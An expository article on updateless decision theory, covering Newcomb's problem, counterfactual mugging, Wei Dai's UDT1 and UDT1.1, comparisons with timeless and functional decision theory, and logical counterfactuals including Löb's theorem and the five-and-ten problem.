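# Updateless decision theory, logical facts, and whether any agent can be rational in every problem

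## Newcomb's problem and the rules for choosing

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each option will lead to. An agent is anything with options, beliefs and preferences, such as a person or a computer program. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is one of several newer decision rules that grew out of Newcomb's problem, an old puzzle about a predictor and two boxes.

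Most decision theorists start from the rule that an agent should pick the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. But the probability of an outcome "if the agent picks this option" can mean two different things, which usually give the same number but give different numbers in Newcomb's problem.

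### Two boxes and a predictor

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor studied the agent earlier and forecast the choice. She put the million in box B if she expected one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. She has since left, and the agent knows all of this.

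| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a predictor whose past forecasts were 99% correct. This section assumes that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, and that the agent cares only about money and values each dollar equally.

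In evidential decision theory, the agent weighs outcomes by their conditional probability given the act, that is, by how likely each outcome would be on the news that the agent had performed the act. News of one-boxing makes it 99% likely that box B is full, and news of two-boxing makes it 99% likely that box B is empty. The sums are then:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

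The evidential agent therefore takes one box, which has a much higher expected payoff. The agent would make the same choice with a less reliable predictor. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* does the same calculation for a predictor whom the chooser trusts at 95%, and gets £950,000 for one box against £51,000 for two. If the predictor is right with probability p, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever 1,000,000p exceeds 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. This is true for any p above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. The philosopher David Lewis derived this threshold in 1979.

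In causal decision theory, the agent counts only what the act would bring about. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe one way to do the calculation, which uses the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and find the point that stands for the agent's act. Cut the arrows that lead into that point, set it to the act under consideration, and recompute whatever lies downstream. The prediction does not lie downstream of the act, so it stays as it was. Write q for the agent's probability that box B is full:

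- One-boxing: q × $1,000,000.
- Two-boxing: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of q. It *dominates* one-boxing, meaning that it is better whatever the predictor did. If a causal agent knows that she is a two-boxer, she will put q at about 0.01 and expect $11,000, just as an evidential agent would. She will also think that leaving box A behind would have given her an expected $10,000. The theories disagree about that last figure because an evidential agent uses a different q for each choice, while a causal agent uses the same q for both.

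Each side has an argument that its supporters find obvious. One-boxers argue from the record, in which nearly everyone who took one box got a million and nearly everyone who took both got a thousand. Two-boxers answer with an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, in which a friend has seen inside box B and has agreed to signal the better choice. She will signal "take both" whether the box is full or empty. The agent knows this without seeing the signal, so two-boxers conclude that the agent should take both. They compare the record to the fact that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, from which nobody infers that an expensive ticket makes a person rich. On this view, the one-boxers did well because the predictor gave them better options.

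According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a causal theorist can grant that a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, while still holding that one-boxing itself is irrational. Some readers find this distinction sensible, while others think it comes close to conceding the argument. Philosophers have argued over the problem for more than fifty years without agreeing.

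Evidential theory also has a problem case. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but some bodily condition causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking is then evidence of cancer but has no effect on the smoker's health. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for such a case. Smoking is worth 1, cancer is worth −10, and the agent's probability of cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she does not. The evidential value of smoking is −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7, and that of abstaining is −10 × 0.2 = −2. So the evidential agent gives up something she enjoys to avoid evidence of a disease that abstaining cannot prevent. The causal agent smokes. Evidential theorists have proposed repairs that let their agent smoke too, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same repairs lead to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who wants to smoke and also take one box therefore needs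 a third rule.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

Predictors who hand out millions are rare. The same conflict turns up in the best-known example in game theory, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, out of contact with each other, each choose to cooperate or to defect. They play once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. With the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use, and the row player's payoff first, the game looks like this:

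| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting pays 1 more. Yet two defectors get 1 each where two cooperators would have had 2.

Now suppose the players are two runs of the same deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, and each knows that the other is identical. A causal agent assigns some probability p to the other's cooperating and holds it fixed, since her choice can't affect the other player's. Cooperating is then worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + 1 × (1 − p), which is 2p + 1. She defects, her copy does the same, and each gets 1. An evidential agent treats her own choice as conclusive evidence of her copy's, so she compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

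Soares and Fallenstein favor cooperation here. They object that the causal calculation gives weight to the two cells of the table with payoffs of 3 and 0, which two copies can never reach. They add that if somebody could rewrite only one of the programs after the copying, the rewritten program should defect. The case for cooperating depends on the two outputs having to match, and rewriting only one program would remove that guarantee. They also observe that a causal agent who knew in advance that she was about to be copied would, by her own standards, rewrite herself to cooperate, because the change would carry over to the copy. After the copying, she would see no reason to make the change, even though her preferences were the same.

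Cooperating can have the higher evidential value even when the two players are not exactly alike. Suppose the other player makes the same choice 90% of the time. The evidential value of cooperating is then 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and that of defecting is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher value whenever the probability of a match is above 75%.

### What makes a problem Newcomb-like

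In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that the two puzzles are the same. He reduced Newcomb's problem to three facts. The agent can choose to take a thousand dollars. The agent may also get a million, but nothing they do now affects whether they get it. They get the million only if a process that could be used to predict their choice comes out a certain way. This process need not happen before the choice, and nobody has to treat its result as a prediction. One good way to predict what a person will do is to watch a replica of them in a replica of their situation. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, the other prisoner is already a replica of sorts in the same situation, so each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem in which the other plays the role of the predictor.

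Lewis's formula for the threshold also applies to the prisoner's dilemma. The required reliability is (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small sum to the large one. For a thousand and a million, this is 0.5005. In the dilemma above, defecting adds 1 to a player's payoff and the other's cooperation adds 2, so r is one half and the required reliability is the 75% just given. Lewis himself would have defected however alike he and his partner were, and would have taken both boxes however good the predictor was. He argued that a person should answer both questions the same way. To those who dismiss Newcomb's problem as fantasy, he replied that prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life.

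Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* calls a problem *Newcomb-like* when the agent's decision can correlate with events outside the agent that the decision does not physically cause. The correlation may come from a predictor, from another agent who reasons similarly, or from a shared cause, as with the smoker. Soares and Fallenstein use the word more narrowly, for problems in which causal agents score badly although high scores are possible. The wider sense is a better starting point because it leaves open which decision theory is right.

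### Policies, priors and logical facts

A *policy* specifies what the agent will do for each thing it might observe. In Newcomb's problem the agent always observes the same thing, so a policy is just an act. If box B is transparent, the agent may see that it is full or that it is empty, and it has two possible acts in each case, so there are four policies. One of them is "take only box B if it is full, and both boxes if it is empty".

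Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this variant, in which the predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to take only box B on seeing both boxes full. A causal agent who sees two full boxes takes both. An evidential agent does too, because she can already see the million and her choice gives her no evidence that it isn't there. A good predictor foresees this, so both kinds of agent will nearly always find box B empty. The evidential agent would pay for a blindfold, because if she couldn't see into the box, she would take only box B and could expect the million. It is odd that following a decision rule would lead an agent to pay to avoid free, accurate information.

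An agent could avoid the loss by comparing whole policies using its *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before it has observed anything. Updateless decision theory is, in brief, the rule of following the policy with the highest expected value under the prior, whatever the agent has seen since. For a coin toss, the prior is clearly one half for each side.

It is much less plain for mathematics. A *logical fact* is a truth that mathematics or a program's code settles by itself, such as a digit of pi or the output of a given program. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about such a fact because the agent has not done the computation, or cannot do it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate how this differs from uncertainty about events with a computer whose program an observer knows. The observer might be unsure of the output because the input depends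 on a coin toss that she did not see. She cannot work out how the coin fell by thinking, so she has to look. Or she might be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and she has not worked it out. She can then find the answer with time and arithmetic, without observing anything.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow doubt of the second kind. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then every mathematical truth implies that it is a 7, including the truth that 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. If the digit is not a 7, she must be certain of that for the same reason. Yet a person who has not computed the digit and knows no shortcut would sensibly give a 7 one chance in ten.

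An agent that chooses by its prior therefore has to decide what probabilities to give the digits of pi. It could be certain of them, like an ideal mathematician, or uncertain, like a reasoner who has yet to calculate them, and the two priors may favour different policies. The difficulty also arises when the agent is a program, because its own output is then a logical fact, as is the output of a copy or of a predictor that runs the same code. Asking what would follow if the agent cooperated may then mean asking what would follow if a fixed computation had a result that it does not have. Arbital acknowledges that nobody has a general method for answering such questions.

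Can one rule for choosing handle an agent's ignorance of logical facts? And can an agent that follows such a rule do best in every problem, meaning that no other agent in its place would have a higher expected payoff?

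## How updateless decision theory chooses

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) wrote his rule for an agent that is a program. The agent has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of data, X, which holds its memories and everything it has sensed. It must return an output, Y, which is its decision. It can't choose Y by running S to see what it returns, because Dai is asking what S should be.

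Dai turned this into a question about what would follow if S returned Y on input X rather than some other output Z. Any program that calls S on X would receive Y and continue from there. A program might also call different code that always gives the same answers as S. What that program does would then depend on what S returns, even though the program doesn't contain S. Dai calls effects like this *logical consequences*, and the theory uses them to account for predictors. A predictor who correctly works out what S returns has computed something that depends on S, even though the agent can't physically affect her.

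Dai treats the physical world as another program, which contains S. The agent may not know which program the world is, so it works from a list of candidates.

### The rule of 2009

Dai's first version of the theory, which he later called UDT1, has four steps:

1. The designer gives the agent a list of programs, P1, P2 and so on. Running a program produces an *execution history*, a record of everything that happens in the run. The designer also supplies a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible combination of histories, one history per program.
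2. The agent receives X and considers each possible output Y.
3. For each Y, a component that Dai calls the "mathematical intuition" assigns a probability to each combination of histories, on the supposition that S returns Y on input X.
4. The agent multiplies the utility of each combination by its probability, adds up the results, and returns the Y with the highest total.

In a formal restatement from 2011, McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the total for an output Y as

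EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E stands for a combination of histories, U for the utility function and M for the mathematical intuition. The sum runs over every combination that the agent or its designers think possible.

Dai says that if the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, they amount to a probability for each program plus a utility for each program's run. These probabilities are the agent's prior, and they stay fixed. An ordinary Bayesian agent *updates* on X by dropping every possibility that conflicts with X and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Dai's agent uses X only to find out which programs each of its possible outputs would affect. It may ignore a program that its output can't affect, because such a program adds the same amount to every option's total.

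Most of the difficulty lies in the third step. Dai called reasoning under mathematical uncertainty an open problem and assumed a subroutine that "somehow" forms the required beliefs. He also asked readers to treat his use of expected utility for this kind of uncertainty as a "temporary placeholder". McAllister adds that how M works is not part of the formalism. UDT1 therefore specifies how an agent should use its probabilities about programs, but not how it should form them.

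### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) describes the problem that best separates Dai's rule from its rivals. Omega, a predictor that never lies, tosses a fair coin. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

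Dai writes this as a short program that takes the result of the toss as its input. On heads, the program calls S and subtracts 100 if the answer is to pay. On tails, it calls Omega's prediction routine, which tries to work out what S would have answered on heads. A single output, S("heads"), therefore affects both runs. With a perfect predictor, the agent's final balance is:

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
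|---|---|---|---|
| Pays when asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuses when asked | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The agent pays because paying has the higher average, by $4,950, which is the figure Nesov gives for the expected gain from being a payer. An agent that updated on seeing heads would ignore the tails column, compare losing $0 with losing $100, and refuse.

Paying can be the better choice even if Omega is sometimes wrong. If Omega is right with probability p about payers and refusers alike, paying is worth 50 + 5,000p on average and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000(1 − p). Paying is better whenever p is above 0.505, which is the threshold Lewis's formula gives for Newcomb's problem when the small sum is a hundredth of the large one. The mathematical intuition only has to assign a sufficiently higher probability to a prediction of paying if the agent pays than if it refuses.

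### Where updating comes back

To show how an agent that never updates can still learn, Dai described an urn that contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time without putting them back. Before each draw, the agent sees the colours so far and states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the colours that appeared. These logarithms are zero or negative, so the best possible score is zero, and confident mistakes lower the score a lot.

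Dai's agent looks for the outputs that give the highest average score over all the orders in which the balls might be drawn. The best output at each step is the proportion of red balls among those left. In Dai's sample run, the agent starts at 0.5, drops to 4/9 after one red ball and to 3/8 after two, then rises to 3/7 after a white one. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would give the same numbers.

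This is because each answer affects the score only in some of the orders. The agent's answer after "red, red" makes no difference in an order that begins with a white ball, so the best answer depends only on the orders that begin with two reds. Suppose k of these continue with red and m with white. An answer of q adds k × log q + m × log(1 − q) to the total, which is highest when q = k/(k + m), the conditional probability of red.

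The same is true in many problems besides the urn. If an agent's response to X affects outcomes only in cases where it sees X, the best response by the prior is also the best response after updating on X. The prior probability of seeing X multiplies the value of every response equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* describes the two methods as giving identical policies in normal problems. They can choose differently when a response to X has effects in cases where the agent never sees X. Omega's payment on tails is such an effect, because it depends on the agent's response to heads.

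### Two copies and the repair of 2010

In 2010 Dai found a fault in his own rule. Suppose Omega copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

UDT1 considers one input at a time. Copy 1 asks what S would return on input 2 if it returned A on input 1. If the mathematical intuition gives the answer A, then by symmetry returning B on input 1 would go with returning B on input 2, and both options look worthless. If it gives the answer B, then by symmetry returning B on input 1 would go with returning A on input 2. The options then look equally good, so copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

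Dai's repair, UDT1.1, has the agent put its input aside and compare whole policies. Here there are four:

| On input 1 | On input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Both copies run the same search and break the tie in the same way, so they settle on the same policy, say the one in the third row. Each copy then looks up its own input in that policy. Copy 1 takes A, copy 2 takes B, and each gets $10.

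In McAllister's notation, the total becomes EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), where f is a whole policy. This calculation doesn't depend on the input the agent receives, so the agent could find the best policy once and then look up its output for each input. The search can be enormous, since two possible outputs and twenty possible inputs already allow more than a million policies. Dai presented his rule as a brute-force search only for simplicity, and expected a real agent to use a cleverer method.

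LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on the discussion site where Dai published the theory, gives another example. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if its answer differs from the one it would have given had the coin landed the other way. A UDT1 agent can take $10. If it treats the two answers as independent and thinks the other one would be "$10" with probability q, then asking for $10 has an expected value of 10q dollars and asking for $20 has an expected value of 20(1 − q) dollars, so it asks for $10 whenever q is above two thirds. A UDT1.1 agent compares policies and chooses the best one, which is to answer "$20" however the coin lands.

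UDT1 could get the $10 each time with a better mathematical intuition, which its formalism allows. Copy 1 would use M to predict that copy 2 will choose B whatever happens, and copy 2 would use M to predict that copy 1 will choose A. But M would have to contain this solution before the agent started to deliberate, and neither Dai nor McAllister explains how the solution would get there. UDT1.1, by contrast, finds it by searching.

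The repair depends on the copies having the same code and the same preferences. Dai doubted that logical dependence alone would produce a good and fair result among agents that differ in both.

### Timeless and functional decision theory

Dai had been trying to reconstruct a theory from forum discussions, because Eliezer Yudkowsky had described it but not yet published it. Yudkowsky set it out in full in *Timeless Decision Theory* in 2010. He extends the causal diagrams of causal decision theory to include computations, among them the one that produces the agent's decision. The agent considers what to expect given each possible result of that computation. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its copy, because the predictor and the copy both depend on the computation. In Yudkowsky's version of the smoking case, the theory gives the same answer as causal decision theory.

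Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented later, starts from the same idea. They compare the agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly they must agree on 6288 + 1048. When a functional agent imagines choosing differently, it imagines a change in everything that depends on the output of its decision function, and in nothing else. In all three theories, the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of an algorithm everywhere that algorithm runs.

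Timeless and updateless decision theory treat observations differently. According to Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on a site for AI alignment research, a timeless agent asks what it would have committed itself to do given everything it has observed so far, while an updateless agent asks what it would have committed itself to do before it had observed anything. In counterfactual mugging, the timeless agent already knows that the coin landed heads, so it keeps its $100. An older entry, LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, instead describes the timeless answer as apparently undefined.

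Functional decision theory belongs with the updateless theories. Its supporters take only box B when both boxes are transparent and they can see the million. In their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares mainly use formulas that pick a single act, but they say in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares policies, and that the choice between the two makes no difference to the problems they discuss.

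MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate the question of updating from the question of what a decision can influence. Their diagrams have one point for the agent's act and another for its *decision rule*, which determines how it acts on each observation. An updating theory evaluates acts in the light of what the agent has seen. An updateless one evaluates decision rules and leaves the observations out. Combining this choice with evidential, causal and logical ideas of influence gives six theories, whose verdicts the three researchers list:

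| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal, updating | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Functional, updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Evidential, updateless | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Causal, updateless | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional, updateless | One box | One box | Cooperate |

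The fifth row shows how much an agent can gain by giving up updating while keeping an ordinary idea of influence. The predictor bases her forecast on the agent's decision rule, so the rule helps cause what is in the box. A causal agent that evaluates rules therefore takes one box. It still defects against its copy, because its own rule does not cause the copy's. MacDermott and colleagues knew of no earlier theory that belonged in the third row, although the Alignment Forum's description of timeless decision theory comes close.

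They also explain why choosing policies is not enough. An agent that sees the million in box B could compare whole policies and still assume that the box is full. The policy of taking both boxes would then look $1,000 better. To follow the policy it would have wanted to commit to, the agent has to compare policies without relying on what it has seen.

UDT and functional decision theory also differ in how they describe dependence. Soares, quoted on LessWrong, recalled that Dai does not endorse functional decision theorists' use of causal-style diagrams. Dai hoped for an account based on ordinary conditional probabilities, from a distribution that represents uncertainty about logical facts. MacDermott and colleagues find the two theories hard to compare because neither has a full formal definition, but they think both are meant to capture the same notion of dependence. Both theories need an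 account of what would happen if a fixed algorithm returned a different output.

AlephNeil (2010), a pseudonymous contributor to LessWrong, argues in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* that an updateless agent smokes in the smoking case. The condition that causes cancer is supposed to influence the choice to smoke, and AlephNeil takes this to mean that it has partly written the agent's code. An updateless agent chooses what code to have as if none had been written yet, so it disregards the correlation between smoking and cancer. A commenter who otherwise praised the explanation thought that reframing the problem to get the right answer looked like cheating.

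### Paying after the coin has landed

Nesov made the case for refusing as strong as he could. The agent did not know about the game until after the toss, so it had no chance to bind itself to paying. Omega will never come back, so a reputation for paying would not help it. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a payer might hope to enrich a counterpart in another branch of the universe, but Nesov rules this out by stipulating that the coin gives the same result in nearly all branches. The agent hands over $100 and nobody gets anything for it. One of Nesov's commenters objected that the toss has already put the agent on the losing side, and paying cannot change the result.

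Defenders of paying reply that the agent should judge its choice by its expected value before the toss, when both outcomes were equally likely and paying was worth $4,950 more than refusing. Another commenter asks the reader to imagine that the coin had landed the other way, and that Omega explained it would have handed over $10,000 but had predicted a refusal. Anyone in that position would wish to have been the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person requires paying when the toss is lost.

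A critic can accept almost all of this and still refuse to pay, arguing that the disposition to pay is worth having before the toss but that acting on it afterwards is a mistake. Causal theorists reason in much the same way about Newcomb's problem.

The defenders' next argument concerns agents who disagree with their own earlier selves. LessWrong calls an agent *dynamically inconsistent* if, given the chance to commit itself early, it would sometimes strictly prefer a different choice from the one it makes when the time comes. The entry supposes that Omega scans the agent in order to simulate it. A causal agent would commit itself to paying if asked before the scan, since the scan would then pick up the commitment. If asked after the scan, it would refuse, even before it knew how the coin had landed. An evidential agent would commit itself at any time until it saw the coin, because it regards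 its choice as evidence of what the simulation does. Both refuse once they have seen heads. (The entry assumes that neither agent suspects that it might itself be the simulation. An agent with that suspicion might pay under any of these theories.)

An updateless agent doesn't need to bind its later self, because the later self follows the policy that the earlier one would have chosen. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a practical advantage, since commitments take foresight and often money, and nobody can make one for a problem they haven't foreseen. They also note that a functional agent never expects to be harmed by information. The same is true of an agent that follows the best policy by its prior, because it can choose a policy that ignores the information, as long as learning it doesn't change how others treat the agent. Demski's *Understanding Trust* states the underlying principle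 that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one.

Not everyone accepts the principle. Yudkowsky and Soares name two causal theorists, Simon Burgess and James Joyce, who hold that this kind of inconsistency over time can be rational. It is also normal for a later self to overrule an earlier one after learning something new. A traveller who planned to drive to the coast should change her plans if she hears that the road has flooded. Defenders reply that her earlier self would have approved of the change, because "drive unless the road floods" was the better policy all along. The agent, however, would not have approved of a policy of refusing on heads before the toss.

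LessWrong gives a more everyday example of the same disagreement. Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. In standard game theory the threat isn't credible, because once Bob has stolen, revenge would only add to Alice's losses. Suppose that Alice loses 10 from a theft and another 50 from taking revenge, and that Bob is certain to steal if she would let it go. Her expected loss is 10 if she would let it go, and 60 times the probability that he steals anyway if she would take revenge. Revenge is the better policy when that probability is below one in six. But if Bob does steal, an updateless Alice has to carry out the threat and lose the full 60.

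Another version of Omega's game is harder for the critic to answer. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent that would pay on both results gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands. An agent that updates, and treats its response to the other result as something it can no longer affect, refuses either way and gets nothing. Ignoring the other result can therefore guarantee a worse outcome, but it doesn't follow that an agent should accept a real loss in Nesov's original game, where an unlucky payer does end up worse off than a refuser.

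The critic assumes that an agent should care only about outcomes that its evidence leaves open, and should no longer choose by its prior once it has better information. The defender assumes that the agent should still use the prior to choose its policy, so that $10,000 in a case that did not happen can outweigh $100 in the case that did. AlephNeil supports the defender's assumption with substantial philosophical claims, including that all outcomes of a random event occur in parallel universes. Nesov's stipulation about the coin removes most of that support.

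A less metaphysical defence starts from the designer's point of view. In a comment under his post, Dai considered a rule under which an agent does what its creator would have wanted. The creator imagines a table with the best output for every input, and the agent returns the entry for the input it receives. A creator who writes the table before the toss would put "pay" under "heads", since this gives the highest expected value at the time of writing. The argument is persuasive for someone building an agent, but less so for an agent that has no creator or doesn't share its creator's aims.

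An updateless agent needs a prior over the games it might face, as well as over coin flips. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", which pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and otherwise meets Omega, paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950(1 − p) and refusing has an expected value of $10,000p. Refusing is better when p is above about 0.33. Other commenters replied that Nesov's problem gives no reason to take No-mega seriously, and that one could just as easily invent a third predictor that rewards payers. Their reply is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about which predictors are likely, which Dai's rule does not supply.

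## Supposing that a fixed algorithm had a different output

If an agent is a deterministic program whose code leads it to cooperate, then "this agent defects" is mathematically false, like "6288 + 1048 = 7337". To compare its options, the agent still has to suppose that it takes each one, and all but one of these suppositions contradict mathematics. A *logical counterfactual* is a claim about what would be the case if an algorithm gave an output that it does not give. Philosophers call such claims counterpossibles.

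Ordinary logic can't separate sensible counterpossibles from silly ones, because anything follows from a contradiction. If an agent provably cooperates, then "if it defected, it would get 3" and "if it defected, it would get 0" are both provable. Yet people seem able to tell which counterpossibles are sensible. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. One can imagine how the internet's encryption would fail if P equalled NP, and this would still seem sensible after someone proved that P and NP differ.

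Probability theory has the same problem. The probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent that is certain it won't do A has to divide zero by zero. An ideal Bayesian that knows its own code always has this problem, because it has no logical uncertainty about what it will do.

A real agent's hardware could fail, so it is never quite certain of its output, but this uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. The agent would be imagining a hardware failure, not its algorithm having a different output. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It associates going right with being damaged, expects a bad outcome, and goes left, even if there is nothing wrong with the right-hand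 path.

The designer could instead force the agent to try every action occasionally, at moments it can't foresee. This gives the agent real data about its options, but the data are sometimes misleading. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare random theft may be profitable, since the interviewer can't predict it or may excuse it as a fluke, but if the agent stole routinely, it would not get the job.

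### Searching for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, took a different approach in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). His agent is a program inside a larger program, the world, which returns a number that the agent wants to be as large as possible. The agent can read the code of both. It works as follows:

1. Search, up to some maximum length, for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent returns a, the world returns u".
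2. Find the largest u among the statements proved.
3. Return the a that goes with it.

In Newcomb's problem, the world calls the agent's code once to fill box B and again to work out the payoff. From the world's code alone, the agent can prove that one-boxing implies $1,000,000 and two-boxing implies $1,000, so it takes one box. The premise that it two-boxes is therefore false, but this is harmless. If the agent proved during its search that it doesn't two-box, it could also prove that two-boxing yields a trillion dollars, since a false premise implies anything. It would then two-box, and its axioms would have proved something false. Sound axioms prove only truths, so the agent never finds such a proof during its search. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) concludes that the agent's options look to it like consistent descriptions of possible worlds, although all but one of them are impossible.

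The argument shows that the agent will not overrate an option it rejects, but the agent could still underrate one. A commenter on Slepnev's post imagined that the search finds "action 1 implies 5" and "action 2 implies 1,000". The agent takes action 2, which makes both statements true. The first is true only because its premise is false, so it does not show that the agent would have received 5 by taking action 1. The commenter expected no trouble unless the world was so complicated that the proofs became too long to find.

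### Löb's theorem and the five-dollar bill

In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that reasons by proof and underrates the $10 so badly that it takes the $5.

The failure comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Suppose such a system can prove that *if* a sentence P is provable, *then* P is true. Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove P itself. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that":

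□(□P → P) → □P

The system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can already prove. This is surprising because the statement looks like a harmless assumption that the system's proofs are reliable, so it seems the system should be able to prove it for any sentence.

In the example, the universe is a program that returns 10 if the agent takes the $10 and 5 if it takes the $5. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, the universe returns x, and if I take the $10, it returns y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, the universe returns 5, and if the agent takes the $10, the universe returns 0". The argument then runs:

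1. Suppose P is provable. A long enough search will find a proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The universe returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent did not take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false premise counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The steps so far use only the code of the two programs, so the formal system can prove this conclusion too.
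6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it yields nothing, and the proof is correct only because the agent rejects the $10. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because finding the proof already takes a long search. The agent can also prove that taking the $10 yields $10, but under its rule it acts only on proofs that favour the $5.

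Demski and Garrabrant admit that this rule is slightly rigged, because it makes taking the $10 the default. A fairer agent would search for proofs about what its actions lead to, shortest first, and take the better action according to the first one it finds. In the simple universe above, it takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they hardly grow when the universe's code becomes harder to analyse. If someone replaces the universe with an equivalent but more convoluted program, the agent finds a spurious proof first. Making the agent unsure what problem it faces doesn't help much either, because an agent that is 95% sure it is in the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake when it reasons about that case.

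### Playing chicken

Slepnev published a repair in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) and credited it to Nesov and himself. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. It uses the oracle only to learn whether a sentence has a proof, so it no longer needs to limit the length of its search. The agent first "plays chicken with the universe", which means that if the formal system proves the agent will not take some action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it looks for a provable payoff for each action. In Benson-Tilsen's (2014) description, it then chooses the action with the highest provable payoff.

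In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's first rule is to do whatever it has proved it won't do. Suppose the system proved that taking the $10 yields $0. It can also prove from the universe's code that taking the $10 yields $10, so it would prove that the agent does not take the $10. By its first rule, the agent would then take the $10, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore contains no such spurious proof, and the agent takes the $10 without ever having to apply the rule.

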